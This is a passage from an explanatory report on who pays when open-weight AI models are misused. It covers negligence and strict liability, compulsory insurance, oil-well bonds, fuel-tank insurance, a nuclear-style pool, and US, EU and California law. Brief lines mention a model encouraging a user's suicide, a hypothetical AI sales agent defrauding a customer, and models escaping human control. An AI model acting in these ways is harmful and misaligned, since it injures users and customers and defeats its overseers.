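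His argument about insolvency depends on this leniency. Suppose the court requires the advanced regime and the developer has only the basic one. Half of the catastrophes under the basic regime would also have happened under the advanced one. A victim who had to prove that carelessness was more likely than not the cause would fall just short, so the developer would owe nothing and would choose the basic regime, at a total cost of $10 million. If the jury could infer causation, as in *Zuchowicz*, the developer would again expect to pay for every catastrophe and would choose the advanced regime.

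In lawsuits over DES, a drug that many companies sold, courts also let victims who couldn't identify the manufacturer claim from each company according to its market share. In the earlier example of a picture that could have come from any of four companies' models, a court could in principle make each company pay a quarter of the damages if their market shares were equal. But nobody counts the copies of an open-weight model, and the most downloaded model isn't necessarily the one that people use most for abuse.

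Proving carelessness usually requires an expert and can be expensive. Many of the independent specialists who test advanced models used to work for the developers, and Ramakrishnan suspects that many still own shares in them. The organisations these specialists now work for also rely on the developers for access to models. He would therefore let a jury infer carelessness when a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide. This would do little for victims of misuse, because a model that swaps faces for a fraudster is working properly.

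American negligence law mostly protects people from physical injury and property damage. It imposes a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, so victims of romance fraud and fake nudes, such as the woman who lost her savings to the fake Steve Burton, might have no negligence claim against a developer, however careless it was. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty to models that act much as a human wrongdoer would, such as an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. It is less clear whether this would cover a model that only supplies the face for a human fraudster. A legislature could make developers liable for these losses, but it would have to do so explicitly, whether it made them pay for all misuse or only when they were careless.

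### Testing and disclosure

Liability gives developers reasons both to look for dangers and to avoid learning about them. A company that tests its product and keeps records can use them to show that it took care. But victims can use the same records to help prove what caused their injuries, or to show that the company knew about a danger and released the product anyway, which could lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan notes that lawyers know this problem well from toxic chemical cases.

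Suppose people who misuse a model would cause $50 million of harm, and victims could prove the source of 20% of it. A strictly liable developer would expect to pay $10 million. Testing would lead to repairs that cut the harm to $40 million, but the test records would let victims prove the source of 40% of it. The developer's expected payment would rise to $16 million, so it would do better not to test, even if testing were free. Under negligence, the developer might pay nothing if the testing persuaded a court that it had been careful. Testing would leave it worse off, though, if the tests revealed a serious danger and it released the model without fixing it.

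Open-weight models are hard to trace, which creates a similar problem. In the earlier choice between hosting a model and publishing it, strict liability favoured hosting because victims could trace all the harm. Suppose they can instead trace 90% of the harm from the hosted model, thanks to its usage logs, and 5% of the harm from the published one. The developer would then expect to pay $18 million if it hosts the model and only $5 million if it publishes it, so strict liability would encourage it to publish, which is the more dangerous option.

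Ramakrishnan points out that negligence could still discourage the riskier release, because a court may find it careless. If a court found publishing careless and hosting careful, the developer would owe $5 million for publishing and nothing for hosting. That is an improvement, but the developer would still publish if doing so earned it an extra $10 million. Victims would have to trace more than 10% of the harm to change its decision.

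Lawsuits can also reveal a developer's conduct. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had compressed months of planned safety evaluation of its hosted model GPT-4o into a week. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly. Under negligence, victims have more reason to investigate such decisions because they must prove fault. Ramakrishnan expects them to investigate under either rule, however, because evidence of bad conduct tends to increase damages.

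### Regulation before release

Ramakrishnan concludes that liability can't be the main way to control the most dangerous models. Developers know far more about the risks than anyone else, and every liability rule leaves them some reason to avoid looking for dangers or to gamble when they might go bankrupt. A developer already facing ruinous damages might take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their models' risks, and to let government officials or independent experts check that they do. The rules could range from public disclosure to the close supervision that governments give nuclear power plants.

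He has become more worried about these risks since 2024, when he wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared. He now says they are emerging.

In Weil's example of the $200 billion catastrophe, a regulator could require the comprehensive safety regime before release. The developer would then have to spend the $200 million on it or withhold the model, no matter how likely it was to be sued or how little it could pay. But the regulator would need to know that the regime existed and was worth the money. Weil doubts that government agencies can keep up with the companies they regulate, and expects them to make some rules too strict and others too lax. He also thinks regulators are good at enforcing known precautions but bad at getting companies to find new ones.

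Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could also improve liability law. A developer found liable could owe extra damages if it had failed to look for the harm, disclose it or hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable if it had not hired such evaluators. These changes would reduce the advantage of staying ignorant, though he doubts they would eliminate it.

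Weil, who wants liability to remain central, accepts that open releases may need some direct regulation. If terrorists built a weapon with a modified version of one of Meta's open models, he thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable. But suppose Chinese companies learned from Meta's model, OpenAI hurried to stay ahead of them, and OpenAI's next model hurt someone because the company had skipped some precautions. Meta's release would have contributed to the injury, but no court would make Meta pay for it.

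## Would compulsory insurance or proof of assets help?

The law can require people to prove, before they do something dangerous, that they could pay for the damage. Drivers usually need liability insurance, and firms that transport hazardous waste often have to show that they have enough money or insurance to cover an accident. A similar rule for AI could ensure there is money to collect, but it wouldn't make misusers easier to find.

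### What a requirement changes

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares asset requirements with compulsory insurance. Under an asset requirement, people may take part in an activity only if they own at least a set amount. Under compulsory insurance, people who own less may take part if they buy enough cover to make up the difference. Someone with $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm expects to pay only $1,000, a tenth of the expected harm. If that person has to buy $500,000 of cover, the premium alone is $5,000.

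The payments firm from the earlier examples has a 20% chance each year of losing $100,000 of other people's money, and its owner could cut that to 5% by spending $10,000 worth of time on checks. Suppose the law makes the firm buy $100,000 of insurance, and insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay out.

| Firm's assets | Requirement | Does the owner check? | Firm's expected cost | Total cost including victims' losses |
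|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | None | No | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| $20,000 | Cover, and the insurer can see the checks | Yes | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| $20,000 | Cover, but the insurer can't see them | No | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| $80,000 | None | Yes | $14,000 | $15,000 |
| $80,000 | Cover, and the insurer can see the checks | Yes | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| $80,000 | Cover, but the insurer can't see them | No | $20,000 | $20,000 |

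An insurer that can see whether a firm runs the checks charges $5,000 if it does and $20,000 if it doesn't, so both firms check. If the insurer can't see this, it charges both $20,000 because it expects neither to check. The firm with $80,000 used to run the checks to protect its own money, but it has no reason to once the insurer pays for everything. Economists call this moral hazard.

Even the second kind of insurance improves the decision whether to act at all. Suppose the system is worth $12,000 a year and does $20,000 of expected harm. Without an insurance requirement, the firm with $20,000 will run it. If the firm must pay a $20,000 premium, it will switch the system off.

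Most of the statutes Shavell examined let people count their own assets towards the total. The firm with $80,000 would then need only about $21,000 of cover. It would still have almost $79,000 of its own to lose, so it would keep checking even if the insurer couldn't see whether it did. But paying the premium can weaken care a little. Someone with $200,000 who pays a $30,000 premium has only $170,000 left to lose in a disaster that exceeds the cover.

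An asset requirement doesn't weaken care in this way, but it excludes people. A minimum of $70,000 would exclude the firm with $20,000. That is good if the firm's system is worth $12,000 a year, but if the system is worth $30,000, society loses $10,000, because the firm would have done more good than harm even without checking. Shavell shows that the best asset requirement is always lower than the possible harm. Someone whose assets almost cover the harm behaves almost as well as someone who can pay in full, so excluding them gains little.

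Compulsory cover can exclude people too, if they can't afford the premium. A firm with $3,000 can't pay even a $5,000 premium in advance unless a bank will lend against its future earnings. Shavell finds that the best insurance requirement beats the best asset requirement when insurers can see how much care a firm takes, and that either may be better when they can't. He also thinks neither requirement tends to be desirable when a firm harms only its own customers, since they can take the risk into account before they buy. Victims of deepfake fraud have usually never dealt with the model's developer, so that objection doesn't apply to them.

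### Insuring misusers and insuring developers

Compulsory insurance would be hard to enforce because nobody can ask a person running a downloaded model at home for proof of insurance, as police can when they stop a driver. A fraudster also won't buy a policy just because another law requires it, and insurers wouldn't want to sell him one. Gilles (2006) explains in *The Judgment-Proof Society* that liability insurance almost always excludes harm that the policyholder causes on purpose.

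Insurance wouldn't deter the fraudster in the running example much, even if an insurer sold it. The fraudster causes $200,000 of harm and has a 1% chance of being held liable, so a fair premium for full cover would be $2,000. That is more than the $100 the fraudster now expects to pay, but far less than the $50,000 gain. In the formula for the expected payment, insurance raises t (the money a court can collect) but doesn't change a (the chance of liability).

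Insurance suits careless firms better. A law could require a business to carry insurance before it lets a model move other people's money. If the law let firms or individuals rely on their own wealth instead of insurance, it would have to define assets narrowly. Gilles points out that many Americans are judgment-proof without being poor, because state and federal laws protect much of their income, homes, trusts and retirement savings from creditors.

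A developer is easier to insure than a misuser because it can show a policy before it publishes the weights. It also doesn't intend the fraud, so the usual exclusion for deliberate harm needn't apply. But the premium again reflects only the claims the insurer expects to pay. If misusers cause $100 million of harm a year with a model and victims can trace 5% of it, the premium will be about $5 million.

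A large developer could pay that $5 million without insurance, so making it buy cover would add little deterrence. The requirement would matter for a developer with only $1 million, which would otherwise expect to pay no more than that. No insurer will cover a $500 billion catastrophe. Compulsory cover therefore helps most with harms that are larger than the developer's assets but small enough for insurers to pay.

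The cover would also have to last. A driver who stops paying premiums has to stop driving, but when a developer lets its policy lapse, millions of copies of its model stay in use. A developer could therefore buy one year's cover, publish the weights and go out of business. To prevent this, the developer would have to pay or set aside the money at release, which would be close to $50 million if traceable harm came to $5 million a year for ten years.

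### How firms put their assets out of reach

A company can own valuable assets and still have little that victims can collect. Taxi and livery accidents in New York rose by 41% in the 1990s, and many of the people injured won in court but couldn't get their money. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) describes how taxi owners avoided paying. Most of the city's 12,000 taxis carried minimal insurance. Each taxi's medallion, or licence, was worth about $275,000, but owners had often borrowed so heavily against it that little was left for victims. Owners of large fleets also split them into companies that held two or three medallions each.

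In Che and Spier's example, an entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a medallion and will earn $200 with it. An accident would cause $1,000 of harm, and the entrepreneur can cut its probability from 20% to 10% with effort worth $18. The table shows what the entrepreneur would lose and what victims would get after an accident under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Entrepreneur's stake | What the effort saves | Careful? | Victims collect |
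|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrows $300, lender paid first | $200 | $20 | Yes | $200 |
| Borrows $300, victims paid first | $167 | $16.70 | No | $500 |
| Borrows $300, lender liable for the rest | $111 | $11.10 | No | $1,000 |
| Borrows $500 and spends the extra $200, lender paid first | $0 | $0 | No | $0 |

Paying victims first gets them more money after an accident but makes accidents more likely. The lender then risks losing its loan, so it charges interest, which leaves the entrepreneur with less to lose. Making the lender liable raises the interest further. The last arrangement is the worst for victims, and the entrepreneur would choose it if the law allowed. Che and Spier would let lenders come before victims only up to a fixed limit, $300 in this case. Any further loan would rank behind the victims' claims, so the entrepreneur would gain nothing by borrowing more.

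It is less clear how many large companies restructure themselves to avoid liability. Che and Spier cite Ringleb and Wiggins, who attributed a 20% increase in the number of small American corporations between 1967 and 1980 to large corporations moving risky work elsewhere. But Che and Spier also cite research finding that the oil industry responded to greater liability by bringing more of its operations together.

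An AI developer could get around an asset requirement by borrowing against its data centres, or by having a subsidiary with almost no money publish the weights. Such a subsidiary would be unusually easy to run because a free model needs no sales staff or customers. The requirement would therefore have to subtract secured debts and apply to the company that releases the model. Insurance is harder to get around because the developer can't promise the policy's payout to a bank.

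### Bonds for oil wells in Texas

Oil companies have to plug their wells when production ends. If a company goes bankrupt first, the state may have to pay to plug the "orphan" well. In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring all oil and gas operators to post a bond, a guarantee that another company will pay the state if the operator doesn't. The requirement applied to each operator when it renewed its annual licence, starting in March 2002.

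Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this timetable to measure the effects by comparing the output of firms that already had bonds with that of firms still waiting to renew. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms couldn't choose when to comply. The figures in the table come from Boomhower's online appendix.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Firms leaving the industry during the first year | Up 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10% |
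| Output of the smallest 80% of firms | Down 5% |
| Orphan wells per lease left by departing firms | Down 65% |
| Violations of water-protection rules | Down about 25% |
| Blowouts per active drilling rig | Down 69% |

Among the smallest fifth of firms, 28% left in 2002, up from 17% the year before. The rate for the largest fifth stayed at about 7%. Smaller firms also transferred many of their leases, especially the better ones, to other operators.

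Neighbouring Louisiana did not have the same increase in departures. When Boomhower used it as a comparison, the estimated effect on departures was 7.5 points, and the estimated fall in blowouts was 51% instead of 69%. The results for violations and blowouts are less certain than those for output because they rest on statewide changes after the law passed, when other things could have changed too. But Boomhower checked the other rules Texas introduced at the time and found most were procedural.

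Some of the improvement came from driving firms out. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, reports that the small drillers with the worst environmental records left the market. Larger firms took over most of their production, so Texas oil output fell little. But if a similar requirement led a university not to publish a model for a minority language, there might be no larger developer ready to take its place.

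The bonds haven't solved the problem permanently. Texas had more than 12,000 orphan wells by April 2026, 37% more than a year earlier, according to Oil and Gas Watch's *Texas’s orphaned well count continues to grow*. Older wells keep passing to smaller companies that can't afford to plug them. The size of a bond depends on how many wells a company has, as Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift* notes, and that may have little to do with the cost of plugging them. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry’s Slow Death* describes companies that would rather go bankrupt than plug their wells to recover a tiny bond. A bond for releasing an AI model would similarly need to reflect what that model could do, and would have little effect if it were too small.

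### Insurance for underground fuel tanks

Petrol stations are a better test of whether risk-based premiums make firms more careful. Underground fuel tanks can rust and leak into drinking water, and the cleanup can cost more than a small station is worth. In the late 1980s the US government began requiring tank owners to have $1 million of cover. Private insurance was scarce and expensive, so Michigan, Illinois, Indiana and many other states set up public funds that met the requirement. Station owners typically paid a flat $100 a year per tank, and a tax on petrol supplied most of the money.

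The funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money by the mid-1990s. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims and made owners buy private insurance from July 1995. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) shows how much the price of private insurance depended on the tanks.

| A station's three tanks | Private premium in 1997 | Typical state fund fee |
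|---|---|---|
| New fibreglass tanks | $825 to $1,350 | $300 |
| Coated steel from 1991 | $1,250 to $1,500 | $300 |
| Bare steel from 1985, with rust protection | $1,500 to $3,500 | $300 |
| Bare steel from 1975, without rust protection | $3,800 to $5,610, and one insurer refused | $300 |

These differences were large enough to influence what owners bought. A double-walled tank cost up to $3,000 more than a basic one but saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, after discounting. A station in a state fund saved nothing by choosing the better tank.

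Yin and colleagues studied 14 years of records on about 236,000 tanks in Michigan, Illinois and Indiana. After Michigan switched to private insurance, the share of its tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to the other two states. They estimate that the change prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

Owners with private insurance might have hidden leaks to avoid higher premiums, which would make the result look better than it was. Yin and colleagues think this is unlikely because Michigan inspected 30% to 40% of its tanks each year, failing to report a leak could cost $11,000 a day, and buyers usually test the soil before they take over a station. There is also little sign that private insurance drove an unusual number of stations out of business, since the number of sites with tanks fell by about 7% a year in both Michigan and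 Illinois.

Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that insurance can work where fines don't, because small firms escape fines by declaring bankruptcy, while an insurer collects its premium before any harm occurs.

AI insurers would have a harder job than tank insurers, who know from long experience that bare steel rusts and can check whether a station has replaced it. An insurer could check whether a developer had filtered its training data or tested a hostile version of the model, but it has few past claims from which to estimate how much these precautions reduce misuse. A single weakness in a popular model could also lead to thousands of claims at once, whereas tanks leak one at a time.

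### Insurers are retreating from AI

Many businesses may already have some AI cover without having asked for it. A liability policy that doesn't mention AI may still pay when AI causes an injury. Insurers call this "silent" cover. They had the same problem with hacking, which policies at first didn't mention and insurers later excluded and covered separately. The law firm Fenwick says AI seems to be following a similar path.

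Insurance exclusions for generative AI are spreading. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard forms for American insurers, has introduced three optional exclusions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising from generative AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The insurer Hamilton has used wording that excludes claims "in any way involving" generative AI, according to the insurance-law blog Policyholder Pulse.

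Some exclusions apply to developers as well as users. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced what it calls an absolute AI exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and the management of other people's money. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* warns that exclusions of this kind remove cover completely when AI use or development is involved. A developer with such a policy would have to pay misuse claims itself.

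Nobody knows yet how many insurers will use the exclusions. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by the insurance agents' trade association Big “I”, quotes a prediction that 95% of insurers would adopt the ISO forms immediately. In July 2026, one of the people who wrote the forms told Insurance Journal he didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them.

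By November, AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most clients hadn't checked theirs, according to Lucas (2026) in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*. Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to help insurers price AI risks, says most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, reports that many have lost AI cover. Other policies still don't mention AI, which could lead to disputed claims, according to Rosanes (2026) in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*.

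The reinsurer Munich Re and the AI insurer Armilla both offer specialist cover, but it is unclear whether any policy would pay if a stranger downloaded a developer's weights and used them for fraud. Insurers have good reasons to avoid that risk, because neither they nor the developer can monitor the users or cut them off. Ordinary general liability policies might not have helped much even without the new exclusions, because savings lost to a romance scammer don't fit easily under bodily injury, property damage or personal and advertising injury.

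Court cases so far also give insurers little evidence of how often people misuse open-weight models or what a court would make the developer pay. A study by the insurance broker Gallagher found more than ten times as many AI-related lawsuits in 2025 as in 2021, but most AI cases have concerned matters such as copyright, privacy, discrimination and what companies told their shareholders.

A law requiring cover that insurers won't sell would in effect ban open releases. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS proposes four policies through which the US government could help build an insurance market, which he presents as a way to speed up the use of AI. Deterrence also depends on the price of cover, because cheap cover that ignored risk would help developers release more models without giving them a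 reason to make those models safer.

### A shared pool, as for nuclear power

Nuclear power plants can also cause more damage than their owners or any single insurer could pay for. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which dates from 1957, American operators buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all operators contribute up to a fixed amount. If the damage exceeds the combined total, Congress decides whether the public should pay.

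Suppose ten AI developers form a similar pool. Each buys $1 billion of private cover and promises up to $5 billion towards any member's accident, so $51 billion is available for a catastrophe that one of them causes. That is much more than one policy would provide, but only about a tenth of a $500 billion loss.

The pool would give its members a reason to watch one another. A precaution that cut the chance of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would save the developer $50 million in expected contributions and the other nine members $450 million. The developer might not spend $200 million on the precaution, but the others would want to make it a condition of membership. The other members know more about AI than most insurers or officials do, but they also compete with the developer and might use safety rules to stop it from publishing weights that undercut their paid services.

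A pool could also pay victims when investigators know that the attacker used a member's model but can't tell which member's. It would work less well if the attacker used a model from a foreign developer that never joined. A government can refuse to let a nuclear plant run until its owner joins a pool, but it has no such control over weights published abroad.

The remaining $449 billion is harder to deal with. The government could promise to pay it, which would protect victims, but developers would ignore that part of the risk if the promise were free to them. The government could charge them a fee that rose with the danger, but it would then have to estimate a risk that private insurers had refused to cover. Under Weil's proposal for punitive damages in near misses, juries would make that estimate.

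### A fund paid for by developers

A public fund could compensate victims more easily than a lawsuit. Someone who lost money to a deepfake would have to show what happened, but wouldn't need to find the scammer or prove which model the scammer used. The fund could also be cheaper to run. Shavell cites a survey in which victims in the American liability system received only 42% of what defendants paid, with lawyers and others taking the rest.

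Suppose five developers pay for such a fund, and misusers of their models cause $300 million of harm a year. If the levy is the same for everyone, each developer pays $60 million. One developer could prevent $20 million of the harm by spending $10 million on safeguards. That would lower each levy to $56 million, but the developer wouldn't spend $10 million to save $4 million. If each developer's levy equalled the harm done with its own model, the safeguards would save it the full $20 million.

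Charging each developer for the harm its own model causes requires evidence that victims of open-weight misuse usually lack. Private insurers of fuel tanks charged more for old steel tanks without waiting to see which ones leaked. A levy could similarly depend on what officials can check at release, such as how well the model's safeguards survive retraining or how much it helps with a cyberattack. The levy would still deter badly if those test results had little connection with actual misuse.

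Political pressure could also keep the levy flat. State tank funds were supposed to require owners to meet technical standards, but an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency told Yin and colleagues that states didn't necessarily refuse to pay owners who had broken the standards. Owners and legislators had come to see the money as an entitlement, and refusing to pay would have delayed the clean-up. Officials would find it just as hard to turn away a fraud victim because the developer had skipped a safety test.

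### Who would be shut out

A strict requirement would be hardest to meet for developers that earn little from their models. Suppose a university wants to publish a translation model that would be worth $2 million a year to speakers of a minority language and whose misuse would cause $10,000 of harm a year. An insurer that can't distinguish it from riskier models might charge $500,000, the average for all of them. A company could borrow against future sales to pay the premium, but the university has no sales, so it would keep the model to itself and society would lose a net $1.99 million a year.

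Small firms may be unable to get cover they can afford. Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Fights Biden Rule Some Say Tries To Price Out Oil* (2025) reports that M&K Oil, a family-owned Wyoming company that drilled its first well in 1974, tried several times to buy a bond for its wells and failed. Its chief executive said he didn't know why. Bonds can be especially hard on small companies because the operator has to repay whatever the bond issuer pays out. Issuers typically demand collateral worth 50% to 100% of the bond, according to AssuredPartners' *What New Mexico’s Plugging and Abandonment Bonding Proposal Could Mean for Operators*. A start-up that had to lock up $10 million before releasing a model might have no money left for testing.

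Volunteers who modify and republish models often have no company, budget or public name. If insurance or proof of assets were compulsory, the careful ones would probably stop publishing, while someone who anonymously publishes versions without safeguards could carry on. A hosting site could ask for proof of insurance before accepting an upload, but it would lose many harmless models, and people could still share harmful ones through file-sharing networks.

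Lawmakers could exempt some developers, but each way of doing so has a drawback. If they exempted small organisations, a large developer could publish through a small one. An exemption for models that were cheap to train could include face-swapping programs. Requiring insurance only for models that tests had shown to be unusually dangerous would spare the university and most volunteers, but no insurer could pay for the worst accidents involving those models.

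## What does the law now require of developers of open models?

No US federal statute makes a developer pay when a stranger misuses its open-weight model, so victims have to rely on tort law, the rules courts have developed for accidents and other wrongs. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prefers existing liability law to new AI rules, although few precedents settle whether developers or users should pay.

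### What a victim has to prove

A victim who sues for negligence must first persuade a judge that the developer owed a duty of care. Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm normally owes one. But judges can decide as a matter of policy that a whole class of defendants does not, which ends the case before a jury hears it. Ramakrishnan notes, for example, that courts have excused car dealers from checking whether their customers have a driving licence.

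Courts expect more of people who keep very dangerous things. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's highest court held that a laboratory that keeps anthrax must guard against someone stealing it to kill people. A model that could help design a pathogen resembles the anthrax, while a face-swapping model is more like the car. Romance fraud victims may also fail at this first step because their losses are purely financial.

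The developer can also argue that the criminal caused the harm. Lawyers call a later act that breaks the link between the defendant and the harm a superseding cause. The Restatement of Torts, an influential guide for American judges, rejects this defense if the risk of that very crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. If publishing a model is careless because people will use it to hack hospitals, the developer can't escape liability by blaming the hacker. A developer that published its own list of likely misuses would find it especially hard to claim it didn't foresee one of them.

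The victim also has to link the harm to the developer's model, and even finding the weights on the perpetrator's seized laptop may not be enough. If five other free models could have written the same phishing email, the developer can argue that the fraudster would have used one of those instead. Courts relaxed the rules on proof for workers with cancer from asbestos, many of whom could not otherwise have recovered damages from any manufacturer. But those workers could often name the products used at their workplaces.

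Some victims might not have to prove carelessness if they sue under product liability, which can require only proof of a defect. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial judge treated a chatbot as a product, though courts disagree about whether social media platforms are products. Product liability applies to sales and other commercial distribution, so it may not cover weights released for free. Ramakrishnan thinks it arguably covers a company that gives weights away for commercial advantage, for example to attract customers to its paid services. It almost certainly doesn't cover a developer with no commercial motive, such as a university that publishes a model for research.

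Courts could extend product liability to non-commercial releases, but it normally applies to everyone in the chain of distribution, so a hobbyist who put a university's model into a free app might have to pay for harm caused by a defect in the model. The extension also wouldn't help most fraud victims, because a model that swaps faces convincingly has no obvious defect.

Suppose a victim who lost $200,000 must prove that the developer owed a duty, that it was careless, that the model is linked to the loss, and that the crime doesn't excuse the developer. If the victim has an even chance of proving each, and the chances are independent, the victim has about a 6% chance of winning. The claim is then worth $12,500 before legal costs, and few lawyers would take it.

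### Does giving a model away earn immunity?

In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) disputes the assumption that developers escape liability by making their models open source. Choi traces this idea to charitable immunity, a doctrine that once shielded American charities from lawsuits and that most courts abandoned during the twentieth century. A hospital that treats poor patients for free still has to treat them carefully, and Choi argues that people who donate code or AI models to the public should also have to take due care, however generous their motives and however large the public benefit.

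On this view, liability doesn't depend on whether a model truly qualifies as "open source", a question many critics of these releases have focused on. Choi's argument also doesn't require strict liability. A university that published a translation model could defend itself by showing that it had taken care to test the model properly first.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, would instead limit liability to "specific implementations of technologies designed to meet particular customer needs". He compares a base model with an electric motor, which someone can put in a blender or a guided bomb. Under this approach, a company that builds a bookkeeping program on a base model would be liable, but the model's developer would not.

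Ramakrishnan calls a complete exemption for developers indefensible, though he is unsure how much they should pay for misuse. Ng's approach works best when an identifiable company has built an application and can make it safer. A romance scammer may run a face-swapping model directly, leaving no application maker to sue. The comparison with a motor also weakens as models do more of the work. Someone who wants a guided bomb has to design one around the motor, but a capable model might do much of the design itself.

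Software companies often try to avoid liability through the licences their customers accept. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, suggests building on this practice. AI systems could negotiate a contract with each business customer, including terms for compensating outsiders, and developers would be protected from lawsuits in return. One reader objected that the main dispute is about what a careless developer owes injured people with whom it has no contract. The proposal would be especially hard to apply to open weights because an anonymous fraudster has no reason to negotiate. A licence disclaimer might stop a user from suing the developer, but a fraud victim would not have agreed to it.

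### What the Supreme Court requires of suppliers

Victims could also argue that the developer helped the misuser commit the wrong. The US Supreme Court has made such claims difficult in the gun industry and in others.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. Relatives of a man killed there sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism law, arguing that the companies knew the group used their platforms and did too little to remove it. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrongdoing, and that the companies had only provided services open to everyone and failed to stop some users abusing them.

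The Court left room for a different result when a supplier's goods are unusually dangerous. It cited *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), where it had upheld the conviction of a drug company that kept mailing a doctor far more morphine than any normal practice could use. This exception might cover a developer that knowingly supplied a terrorist group with a model that gives useful help with biological weapons. It less clearly covers a developer that published the model's weights for everyone and had never heard of the group.

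In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), music companies sued an internet provider that had kept serving subscribers after repeated warnings that they were sharing copied songs. A jury awarded $1 billion, but an appeals court threw out that sum. The Supreme Court ruled in March 2026 that Cox was not liable, because a supplier is responsible for its customers' copyright infringement only if it intended them to infringe. A plaintiff can prove this intent by showing that the supplier either encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it. Two justices agreed that Cox should win but thought this test was too narrow.

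*Cox* is a copyright case, so courts need not apply its test to fraud or fake nudes. If they did, the developer of a general-purpose language model would not be liable even if it knew that some users were criminals. The makers of Haotian AI would have a much weaker defense because they market face-swapping software to scammers. An add-on that undresses people in photographs might also count as tailored to abuse.

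Both rulings concern responsibility for someone else's wrong. A victim can still sue the developer for its own carelessness, such as publishing a dangerous model without testing it. The victim doesn't have to prove that the developer wanted to help anyone commit a crime, but faces all the difficulties of an ordinary negligence suit.

### Europe's new product liability rules

Member states must write the European Union's new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. The directive treats software as a product. Victims need to prove only that a defect caused their injury, not that the manufacturer was careless.

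The new European liability directive covers AI, although the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* expects the directive to help people seek compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software. The directive exempts free and open-source software only if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Its scope is therefore broader than Hyperdimensional suggests in describing the European rules as covering neither open-source software nor AI systems.

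Under the directive's explanatory notes, software counts as open source only if people can freely use, modify and redistribute it, so a model under a restrictive licence may not qualify. Supplying software for money is commercial, and so is supplying it for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. The notes don't settle whether a profit-making company is acting commercially when it gives weights away to win customers for other services.

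| Situation | Could the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A university publishes a model for free, and a defect in it injures someone | Not from the university |
| A company sells a product that contains the university's model, and the same defect injures someone | Yes, from the company |
| A company publishes free weights to attract paying customers, and a defect injures someone | Probably, but courts will have to decide |
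| A fraudster uses the company's model to steal someone's savings | Almost certainly not |

The fraud victim's claim fails for two reasons. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses. A model that does what the fraudster asks is not necessarily defective either. Someone who develops depression after a classmate makes fake nudes of them has suffered a kind of harm the directive covers, but would still have to show that the model was less safe than the public was entitled to expect.

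In other respects, the directive is more generous to victims than American law. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the harm, the manufacturer must still pay the victim in full. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. But the victim has to know which company to sue.

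### California and New York

American states have moved towards requiring developers to publish information rather than pay victims. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes this partly to the controversy over SB 1047, a California bill that would have created some liability for developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which omits SB 1047's liability rules and took effect in January 2026.

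California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to explain publicly how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also tell the state about serious safety incidents and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A victim can't sue under SB 53, but could use a developer's published plan as evidence in a negligence case, especially if the developer had ignored it.

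The law covers misuse as well as models that escape human control, and it doesn't exempt open-weight models. But it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Separate frauds against thousands of people fall outside this definition, even if the losses total more than $1 billion.

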